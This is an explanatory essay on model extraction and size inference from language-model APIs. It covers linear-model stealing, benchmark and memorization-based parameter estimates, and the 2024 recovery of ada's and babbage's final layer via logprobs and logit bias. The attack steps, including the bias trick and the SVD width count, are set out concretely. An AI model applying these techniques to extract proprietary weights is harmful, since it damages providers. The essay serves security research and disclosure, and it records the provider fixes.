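# What API Access to a Small AI Model Reveals, and How Providers Guard Against It

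## What a small model's API exposes and what its provider wants to keep secret

AI companies sell access to language models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's program send inputs to a model on the company's servers and receive the outputs. The customer never receives the model itself. Prices vary widely. In late 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, a small model in the same family. Anthropic's small models are called Haiku, and Google's are called Flash.

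Every answer from a small model carries some information about that model, and occasionally about larger related models, though providers often treat small models as harmless. Since 2016, researchers have used ordinary API access to work out models' sizes, parts of their internals and fragments of their training text. Providers have responded by changing their APIs, sometimes in ways that make them less useful to honest users.

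### From a request to an answer

Suppose a customer sends the words "The capital of France is". The server first runs a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with its number on that list. The model converts these numbers into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers, whose computations depend on the weights, the numbers set by training. The stack ends with one vector, whose length is called the model's hidden dimension, or width. The model multiplies that vector by a final matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token on the list.

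Logits can be any real numbers, so the server turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives token $i$ with logit $z_i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the list held only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logprobs equal the gaps between the logits, so someone who sees all the logprobs knows all the logits, up to one constant added to every score. The server then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

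Most customers read only the generated text, but the response contains much more. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists many of the fields. The other signals below come from the price list, response times and failed requests.

| What the customer observes | What it contains | What it may bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The answer, and the reason it ended | Skill, memorized training text, hidden instructions, faults |
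| Logprobs | On models that support them, values for up to 20 likely tokens at each position | The logits, and through them the final matrix |
| Token counts | Tokens in the input and output, tokens the server had cached, tokens spent on reasoning | The tokenizer, the length of the hidden reasoning |
| Response time | The delay before the answer and between its pieces | Size, design, caching, server load |
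| Price | A public rate per token | Running costs, very roughly |
| Error messages | Why the server rejected a request | The type of model and its limits |

Some of these signals reveal much more than others. Price is a poor signal of a model's size. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the release of GPT-5.6 Luna on July 9 and an 80% price cut on July 30, but the model did not become 80% smaller in those three weeks. Logprobs are the most informative signal because they are precise values computed just one step after the logits. Customers can also change the logits themselves, using a documented OpenAI setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token before sampling. In 2024, researchers used logprobs and this kind of setting to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models.

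Access to logprobs varies from model to model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra does not offer them or let users adjust how randomly it samples. In a user forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported getting some logprobs from GPT-5.1 but an error from other models in the GPT-5 series. According to the error message, reasoning models do not support logprobs, which revealed to the customer that a reasoning model had received the request.

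The timing and size of a response can also reveal information to someone listening on the network. When a server streams an answer in pieces, the size of each encrypted piece hints at the length of the text inside. By default, OpenAI pads the pieces with random characters to even out their sizes, which it describes as a mitigation against side-channel attacks, meaning attacks that use something other than the answer itself. The padding protects against eavesdroppers but hides nothing from the customer, who already has the text and can time its arrival.

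### What the provider wants to keep

The weights come first, since whoever holds them can run the model without paying. Next come the architecture and size, the training recipe and the training data. The provider also wants to hide the standing instructions that some products place before the user's text, and the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. (The API reports how many tokens the reasoning took, which is all that many customers see of it.)

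Providers also want to keep knowledge of a model's faults secret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request, for the GPT-5.6 family. An outsider who finds one has learned something that OpenAI used a great deal of computing to try to find first.

What a provider publishes and what it keeps secret is partly a commercial choice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page lists the model's context window of 1,050,000 tokens and its knowledge cutoff of February 16, 2026, because developers need both facts. The system card describes the training data only by broad types of source, such as the public internet, partners and users, and doesn't name any particular dataset.

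*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives two motives for going after this material. The first is theft of its economic value. The paper's example, a Google model of 340 million parameters that cost $61,000 per training run, is small by today's standards, but the paper adds that finding the right design often costs more than the final run. A leaked design choice can therefore save a rival money even if no weights leak. The second motive is reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies a copy at leisure to find inputs that fool the original or to test whether a given record was in its training data.

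### Model extraction and its kinds

Model extraction means using queries to recover a model's weights or design, or to build another model that copies its behaviour. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study of model extraction against commercial services, and its simplest case requires only school algebra.

A linear classifier that decides between two classes, say "spam" and "not spam", multiplies each of its $d$ input numbers by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the total $t$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Anyone who sees $p$ exactly can recover $t = \ln(p/(1-p))$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant, so $d+1$ queries are enough to find them all, as long as none of the queries is redundant.

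If the classifier has two inputs, a customer can copy it with three queries. If the input (0, 0) returns 0.269, then $t = -1$, which is the constant. If (1, 0) returns 0.731, then $t = 1$, so the first weight is 2. If (0, 1) returns 0.018, then $t = -4$, so the second weight is −3.

On a set of small public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a model of this type, and never more than 113. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, such an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, which is a problem for a business that spends heavily on training and recovers the money by charging per query. The researchers also attacked the live services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts as targets.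 One extraction on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

Returning only the predicted class and withholding the probability slowed extraction but didn't stop it. Attacks that used only class labels needed up to 100 times as many queries. Complexity offers more protection. For a neural network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, the equations are no longer linear, and the team used 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, to get a copy that matched the original on 99.96% of test inputs. A result from such a tiny network is not a sound basis for extrapolating to a language model with billions of parameters and many layers, although the last step of a language model, from hidden vector to logits, is linear.

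Jagielski and colleagues rank an attacker's possible goals by strictness. The strictest is to recover the model's exact parameters. For common kinds of neural network this is impossible from outputs alone, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, in a network whose units output either zero or their positive input, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer. The best an attacker can hope for is a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same output as the original on every input.

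A copy with high fidelity only has to agree with the original on some chosen range of inputs, including those the original gets wrong. An accurate copy has to be as good at the task as the original, but it can reach the right answers in its own way. The two goals differ whenever the original is imperfect. If a model errs on 5% of cases, a copy with perfect fidelity makes the same errors, while a copy that gets everything right agrees with the original only 95% of the time. A commercial rival would prefer the accurate copy, but someone preparing an attack on the original needs the faithful one, because it reproduces the errors they can exploit.

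Functionally equivalent and high-fidelity copies are, in general, hard to extract. Jagielski and colleagues show that an adversary may need on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract certain two-layer networks of width $3k$, where $p$ is the number of values each input can take. For image pixels $p$ is 256, so with $k = 4$ a network only twelve units wide can require about four billion queries. These networks output zero except in a tiny region of their input space, so almost every query returns zero. They are a contrived worst case, and real models are not built this way. But there also seems to be a limit to the fidelity of copies trained on a model's answers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which such copies reached at most 93.4% fidelity, even though the attacker had all the training data and training settings.

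The terms have changed slightly for language models. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) divide extraction into functionality extraction, which copies behaviour, and component extraction, which recovers an internal part such as a layer or a design choice. In component extraction, even a single number such as the hidden dimension counts as a leak. They also observe that most language-model APIs now return only text, which rules out the equation-solving of 2016 and leaves imitation as the main method.

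Imitation usually means distillation, which is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original form, the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, which carry more information than the right answer alone. In the toy example above, the student would learn that "Lyon" is a more likely continuation than "the". With a text-only API, the student learns from the written answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. Distillation is called adversarial when an outsider does it without the provider's permission. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the outsider uses hundreds of accounts that each look like an ordinary user's.

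### Is a small model safe to expose?

There is a sensible case that a small model needs less protection than a large one. It is less capable, so a thief gets less. It is also cheap enough that there is little reason to steal it. A billion output tokens cost $500 from GPT-6 Luna and $50,000 from GPT-6 Astra. A small model is also often older than the provider's flagship. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the available Luna model was still the GPT-6 version from September. Providers have at times acted on this view. The Decoder reported that in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under lighter safety restrictions than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1.

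The capability part of the argument has weakened since. OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Anthropic (2026) gives Claude Haiku 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as the much larger Claude Opus 5. Small models still get somewhat lighter treatment. Anthropic assessed Haiku 5.5 for these risks using only automated tests, without human experts, and OpenAI's system card lists new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity during an answer for Sol and Terra, but not for Luna. These ratings and protections all concern misuse, though, and a model can be dangerous to misuse without holding any secret worth extracting.

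The better objection is that a small model belongs to a model family and may be linked to the larger models in it in at least four ways.

A small model may share training data and a tokenizer with its provider's larger models. OpenAI's system card gives a single description of training data for Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic describes the data behind Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in nearly the same words. If the same document went into a small and a large model, text recovered from the small one also reveals part of the large one's training data. These descriptions are weak evidence of shared data, since providers can use the same boilerplate for quite different datasets. A shared tokenizer would be easier to confirm from outside, because token counts for the same text would match.

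Shared training methods also link a small model to the larger ones in its family. Anthropic says that after the initial training phase, it trained all three of those Claude models toward the values in one document, Claude's constitution. OpenAI describes one approach to reasoning for the whole GPT-5.6 family. Models that learned to refuse in the same way may have the same gaps in their refusals. If so, an attacker can search for those gaps on the model that costs a hundredth as much per query.

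Several models can also share the servers and software around them. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that the two models shared a component. A flaw in a shared cache, filter or message format could expose a flagship model even if the models themselves had nothing in common.

Finally, a small model may be distilled from a larger teacher model. OpenAI describes GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a cheap voice model, as a "distilled reasoning model", but does not name the teacher in its announcement. Anthropic says that Haiku 5.5 learned partly from synthetic data generated by other models, but it says the same of Opus 5.5, so this alone does not show that Haiku was distilled from a larger model. When a small model does have a teacher, its answers indirectly reflect the teacher's and may reproduce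 some of the teacher's habits or faults.

None of these company statements measures how much a query to the small model reveals about the large one. A large model may retain text that a small one has lost, and a student model may fail to learn the very detail an attacker wants. Only concrete cases can test how strong each link is, starting with model size, which providers rarely publish.

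## Estimating the size of undisclosed models from their answers

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, or weights. In 2021 OpenAI sold access to four language models, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, through its API without officially stating their sizes. But its GPT-3 paper had given benchmark scores for eight models with between 124 million and 175 billion parameters. Leo Gao of EleutherAI, an open research group, ran some of the same benchmarks on the API models for the blog post *On the Sizes of OpenAI API Models* (2021) and looked for the closest matches.

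| Model | LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy | HellaSwag | PIQA | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 9.95 | 51.6% | 43.4% | 70.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 9.09 | 54.3% | 43.6% | 70.2% | 52.1% |
| babbage | 5.58 | 62.4% | 54.5% | 75.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 5.44 | 63.6% | 54.7% | 75.1% | 58.7% |
| curie | 4.00 | 68.5% | 68.5% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.00 | 70.3% | 67.4% | 78.0% | 64.5% |
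| davinci | 2.97 | 74.8% | 78.1% | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.00 | 76.2% | 78.9% | 81.0% | 70.2% |

LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. The other three are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Some of these tests separate model sizes much better than others. On Winogrande, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-3's 124-million-parameter and 350-million-parameter versions differ by a tenth of a point, so ada's score is almost no evidence of its size. On HellaSwag, those two versions are ten points apart, and ada scores within 0.2 points of the larger one.

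Gao thought the matches were suggestive but not "ironclad", partly because OpenAI was probably fine-tuning its API models all the time. In 2024, researchers recovered the last layers of ada and babbage and found widths consistent with Gao's matches.

The method depended on OpenAI's table. A HellaSwag score of 54.5% can't be converted into a model size unless someone has published the score and parameter count of a comparable model. The choice of comparison model also matters. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, pointed out that by December 2024 a 123-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model both outperformed the original GPT-4, which Erdil puts at 1.8 trillion parameters. Anyone who sized GPT-4 by matching its scores to theirs would have underestimated its size by more than a factor of ten.

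### Predicting a large model from small ones

Within one family, scores change with size regularly enough to extrapolate. A scaling law describes this change, and a common form is

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $L$ is the loss, the model's average prediction error, which equals the natural logarithm of its perplexity. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. $A$ and $\alpha$ set how large the rest is and how quickly it shrinks. With three unknowns, an outsider needs three models.

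GPT-3's 124-million, 1.3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions have LAMBADA perplexities of 18.6, 5.44 and 3.56. The logarithms are 2.92, 1.69 and 1.27, and the curve through these three points has $E = 1.035$, $A = 0.741$ and $\alpha = 0.448$. At $N = 175$ it gives a loss of 1.108, or a perplexity of 3.03. The real 175-billion-parameter model scored 3.00, so a curve fitted to models of at most 13 billion parameters predicts the perplexity of one thirteen times larger to within about 1%. With only two models, the outsider has to assume a value for $E$. Setting it to zero and using the 1.3-billion and 13-billion models gives a perplexity of 2.50 at 175 billion parameters, which is much too low.

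Using the curve in reverse, to estimate a model's size from its score, is harder. It gives reasonable estimates of 300 million parameters for ada, 1.2 billion for babbage and 5.3 billion for curie. But davinci's perplexity of 2.97 gives an estimate of 350 billion, twice the size of the model it matches. The curve is nearly flat at that size, so a 2% difference in perplexity doubles the estimate. Every method that infers a large model's size from its performance has this weakness.

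Still, a developer that releases the small models of a new family first may reveal something about its plans. If it has promised a certain level of performance, the curve shows roughly what size would deliver it. Training compute can then be estimated with a rule of thumb of about six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. GPT-3's largest version, trained on 300 billion tokens, needed about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. But the number of tokens is a separate unknown. Under the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, a model of the same size would need 3.5 trillion tokens and twelve times the compute.

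Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from the hardware available to train it. Before GPT-4 came out, *GPT-4 Predictions* estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from Microsoft's announcement of a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, assuming it resembled a known Nvidia machine. If a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so ten times more compute can train a model only about three times larger.

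These estimates assume that the large model was trained the same way as the small ones, which often isn't true. Different training data shifts the whole curve. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compared factual recall across 16 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Meta's Llama models consistently scored above the general trend for their size, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models scored below it. Distillation and extra training data both make a small model perform like a bigger one, and Erdil thinks OpenAI distilled GPT-4o from a larger model. Training after the initial phase can also raise or lower scores.

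Mixture-of-experts models pose a different problem because they have two sizes, total and active parameters. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token. A benchmark score may reflect some blend of the two sizes.

### Counting rare facts

Providers of closed models now rarely publish anything like the GPT-3 table, so recent work calibrates on open-weight models from many developers. This requires a test whose scores relate to model size in much the same way across model families and years. Most benchmarks don't meet this requirement. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that models of a fixed size have been gaining about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Li instead measures how many obscure facts a model knows.

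A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, so it has to store it, and better training can't compress it away. If a university's founding year could plausibly be any of about 500 years, the answer carries about nine bits of information. Studies that Li cites estimate that language models store two to four bits per parameter, so each such fact takes up a few parameters.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, using six reference models of increasing ability to decide which tier each question belonged in. The easiest tier includes the capital of Norway. The hardest holds questions that none of the six could answer, such as where a minor river in Arkhangelsk flows. After removing ambiguous questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

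$$\text{score} = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242$$

Each tenfold increase in size thus adds about 16 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.1%, so $\log_{10} N = (0.471 - 0.242)/0.159 = 1.44$, which gives about 28 billion parameters. When Li held out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 either way, or from 9 to 88 billion parameters for Haiku 4.5.

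Even that range may be too narrow for a cautious model, because a refusal scores the same whether or not the model could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. From their overall scores, the formula estimates 49 billion parameters for the newer model and 1.1 trillion for the older one. It's much more likely that Anthropic changed how readily the model declines to answer when unsure than that it made the model twenty times smaller. Later training can also inflate estimates. The method puts Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion.

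An earlier version of Li's paper had bigger problems. It estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread on social media. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that although the earlier version subtracted points for wrong answers, its code raised any negative tier score to zero, while the text stated the opposite. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so inflated the estimates for large ones. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers shared a name. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

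Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days, and that GPT-5.5's estimate ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters depending on the scoring rule and the choice of calibration models. Li conceded that for now the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion. I trust the relationship between size and recall of rare facts more than any single figure for a closed model, as do the critics, whose checks confirmed that newer open-weight models recall no more rare facts than older ones of the same size.

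### Completing famous books

A drawback of rare facts is that one developer's training data may contain them and another's may not. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead uses 37 texts that almost every developer's training data should include, among them *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each model receives between 4 and 24 consecutive words from a text and has to predict the next one. Larger models predict more of these words correctly.

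Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts, or a few million input tokens and usually under a million output tokens. This would cost about a dollar at GPT-6 Luna's prices. But the method works only if the customer can switch reasoning off, since a model that reasons first might work out a word it had not memorized. Nikolić had to leave out several OpenAI and Google models for this reason.

Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open-weight models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, none of them mixture-of-experts. Every held-out prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. For closed models, whose design is unknown, the paper reports only a lower bound. This bound is either half the size given by the fitted curve or the size of the largest calibration model that the closed model clearly outperforms, whichever is larger. On 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the bound ranged from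 11% to 86% of the true size. The halving was necessary because the curve alone had put one 176-billion-parameter model at 302 billion.

The two recall methods give very different size estimates for some small closed models. The estimates below are in billions of parameters, and those for Li were calculated from the published scores and formula.

| Model | Li, estimate | Nikolić, curve | Nikolić, lower bound |
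|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78 | 51 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 99 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96 | 36 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 340 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The estimates for GPT-5.4 mini differ by a factor of 16. The methods also give conflicting results on whether the newer Haiku model is bigger than the older one. Haiku 4.5's refusals to answer probably explain Li's low estimate of its size. The gap for GPT-5.4 mini is harder to explain, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which method is closer because the model's size hasn't been published.

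### Price and speed

Another approach ignores what the model knows and asks what it costs to run. To write a token, a server has to read the weights it is using from memory, so on the same hardware a bigger model is slower and more expensive. (Response times can also give clues to a model's architecture, such as its number of layers.)

In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of serving costs, which assumed Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower at 60 tokens per second and more expensive at $15, had about 400 billion.

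This approach has no calibration set or measured error rate. Erdil thinks the GPT-4o figure "could easily be off by a factor of 2", and the argument also relies on a size for GPT-4 that OpenAI has never published. The hardware, the number of requests a server handles at once and the provider's profit margin are guesses. Competition distorts prices further. Willison (2026), a developer who tracks model pricing, noted that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost exactly the same, as their predecessors had. Rivals matching each other's prices would produce that pattern regardless of model size.

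The three approaches roughly agree, at least for GPT-4o. Erdil's estimate is 200 billion parameters, Nikolić's curve gives 139 billion with a lower bound of 111 billion, and Li's formula gives about 390 billion.

### What an estimate is worth to a competitor

A rival would like to know whether a competitor's new model improved because it grew or because its training got better, since the rival can match growth by spending money but may need research to match better training. Nikolić's lower bound for Google's Flash model rose from 104 billion parameters in version 2.5 to 405 billion in version 3, which suggests growth or a major change of design. The lower bounds for OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are all 111 billion, and Nikolić reads the lack of change between the last two as a sign that OpenAI had stopped adding parameters. That reading is shaky because 111 billion is just the size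 of the largest calibration model that all three outperformed, and the next one up has 124 billion parameters. The curve itself gives estimates of 139, 122 and 163 billion for the three models.

Estimates from recall are less useful for working out a competitor's costs. Li found that recall in mixture-of-experts models follows total parameters more closely than active ones. The cost of each token depends heavily on the active parameters, so a company could estimate a competitor's total accurately and still badly misjudge its profit margins.

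These methods don't recover any of a model's weights, and a competitor who learns the parameter count still has to find the data, work out the training recipe and pay for the training run. Nikolić therefore classes size inference as narrower than model extraction, though it too uses queries to learn something private. The methods rely on trivia answers, lines from *Hamlet*, list prices and response times, all of which are available to any customer. A provider could weaken the recall tests by training its models to forget famous texts or refuse obscure questions, but honest users would then get worse answers.

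## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage

Recall tests and price comparisons give only a range for a model's size, but outsiders have measured a related number, the width, exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reported a width of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For less than $20 in API fees, the researchers also recovered the final matrix of both models, which turns the hidden vector into logits. OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed the results. According to the paper, nobody had previously extracted precise information about the inside of a deployed transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all language models.

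### Why logits reveal the width

A language model's last step is the multiplication

$$z = Wh$$

where $h$ is the hidden vector, $z$ is the list of logits, and $W$ is a matrix with one row per token and $d$ columns, $d$ being the width. A model like ada computes about 50,000 logits from only 1,024 numbers, so most conceivable lists of logits can never occur.

A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows the effect. Its matrix is

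$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and three prompts produce these hidden vectors and logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1, −1) |
| C | (2, 3) | (2, 3, 5, 7, −1) |

The customer never sees the hidden vectors. But C's logits are twice A's plus three times B's, and the logits of any further prompt would also be a mixture of A's and B's. The logits therefore span only two directions, so the width must be two.

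The standard tool for finding such mixtures in lists of 50,000 numbers is the singular value decomposition. The attacker stacks the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$ and factors it as $Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how far the data stretch along each direction. The number of nonzero singular values is the number of independent directions. For the toy model's three logit vectors, the singular values are 9.77, 1.88 and 0.

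In practice, rounding errors turn the zeros into tiny numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for the sharpest drop in the singular values. They tested this on six open-weight models, the largest being LLaMA 65B, and for five of them the estimated width was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768 but was estimated at 757. At the model's normal precision, its hidden vectors use only 757 directions. The other 11 show up at higher precision but contribute very little. The method therefore measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than its official width.

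Normalization could also change the count. Just before the final matrix, almost every language model rescales its hidden vector to a standard length. One common version, RMSNorm, does only that. Another, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries so that they sum to zero, which removes one dimension. With a width of three, for example, all such vectors lie in a plane through the origin, and the count should be two.

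But models with LayerNorm usually add a fixed, learned vector afterwards. This moves the plane away from the origin, so its points span three dimensions again and the count is correct. An attacker can reverse the shift by subtracting the average logit vector from all the others. If the count then falls by one, the model uses LayerNorm, and if it stays the same, the model uses RMSNorm. The count fell for ada and babbage, so the attack revealed their type of normalization as well as their width.

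### Recovering the matrix

The same decomposition also yields the matrix $W$ up to multiplication by an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$, since $U\Sigma = WG$.

Suppose an attacker sends the toy model only prompts A and C and places their logits side by side as the columns of a matrix $W'$. Its rows are (1, 2), (0, 3), (1, 5), (2, 7) and (1, −1), which look nothing like those of $W$. Yet $W'$ can produce every output of the toy model if the hidden vectors change to match, so the attacker cannot tell the two versions apart by querying the model. For example, prompt B's hidden vector becomes (−2/3, 1/3) instead of (0, 1), and its logits are still (0, 1, 1, 1, −1).

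In a real transformer, normalization fixes the length of the hidden vector, which rules out most choices of $G$ but not rotations, since they leave lengths unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that rotating all the hidden vectors and adjusting the earlier layers to compensate can give a model with different weights and identical outputs. Narrowing $G$ down to a rotation is possible in principle, but the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so for OpenAI's models the team settled for recovering $W$ up to an invertible matrix. For ada, $G$ contains about a million unknown numbers, or 2% as many as $W$.

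To check the result, the team chose the $G$ that best aligned the recovered matrix with the real one and measured the remaining error. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in the tests on open-weight models.

### From five logprobs to a full list of logits

At the time of the attack, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens of their choice. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the full list of logits.

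Within one response, logprobs differ from logits only by a shared constant. The response lists only the most likely tokens, but adding a large enough bias to an unlikely token will put it on the list.

Suppose the toy model's API returns only the top two logprobs. For prompt C, these normally belong to the fourth and third tokens, whose logits are 7 and 5. To learn about the fifth token, the customer adds 10 to its logit, raising it from −1 to 9. The response now lists the fifth token with a logprob of about −0.15 and the fourth with about −2.15. The fifth is ahead by 2, so without the bias of 10 it would be 8 behind. Repeating this for the other tokens gives every logit relative to the fourth token's. The common constant stays unknown, but subtracting each list's average from its entries removes it.

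Each response returns five logprobs, one for the reference token and four for new tokens. A full list of 50,257 logits therefore takes about 12,600 queries, and 1,024 such lists take about 13 million. This is consistent with the team's figure of fewer than 20 million queries for ada's matrix. Finding only the width takes fewer queries because the attacker can track only slightly more than 1,024 tokens.

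| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To keep the weights secure, the team did not extract the remaining three matrices. It found the widths of both gpt-3.5-turbo models, which OpenAI confirmed but asked the team not to publish. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo refers to the instruct version, and the chat version would cost four times as much. The method therefore also works on a larger model at a higher price, but it has to be run again for each model because each has its own final matrix.

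### How much of ada this is

If ada has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, like GPT-2, its final matrix holds 50,257 × 1,024 numbers, or about 51 million. That is about 15% of the model if ada has around 350 million parameters, as Gao's benchmark comparison suggests. With the same vocabulary, babbage's matrix would hold about 103 million numbers, or about 8% of the model if babbage has 1.3 billion parameters.

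The attack recovers a much smaller share of a large model's parameters than of a small one's, because the final matrix grows in proportion to the model's width, while each layer below it grows roughly with the width squared. LLaMA 65B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its final matrix has 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total.

The team did not recover the other 85% of ada, the layers that process the prompt and compute the hidden vector. The stolen matrix can't generate text without them. Carlini and colleagues see "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer. They suggest that it might help with other attacks, or that changes in it might reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works, but they tested neither idea.

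### A second estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time. For their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware, so they sorted the answers by the gap between the top two tokens, which differed from copy to copy. They estimated that this would raise the cost of mapping all possible outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from $512 to $2,724.

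The singular values dropped off somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless estimated the width at about 4,096. They argued that widths are traditionally powers of two, and that errors in the data can only make the width look larger. If 504 of the outputs were corrupted, for example, a width of 4,096 would look like 4,600. They guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width do.

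The upper limit is much better supported than the figure of 4,096. OpenAI has used widths that aren't powers of two, including those of babbage-002 (1,536), GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. A width of 4,608 (nine times 512) would fall inside the measured range even if no outputs were corrupted. Carlini and colleagues know the true widths of the two versions they tested, but they have kept their promise not to publish them.

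### What Google and OpenAI changed

Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable. Carlini's team say in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that they had the idea in 2020 but only realized in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day waiting period, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the paper came out later that month. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never let customers bias logits.

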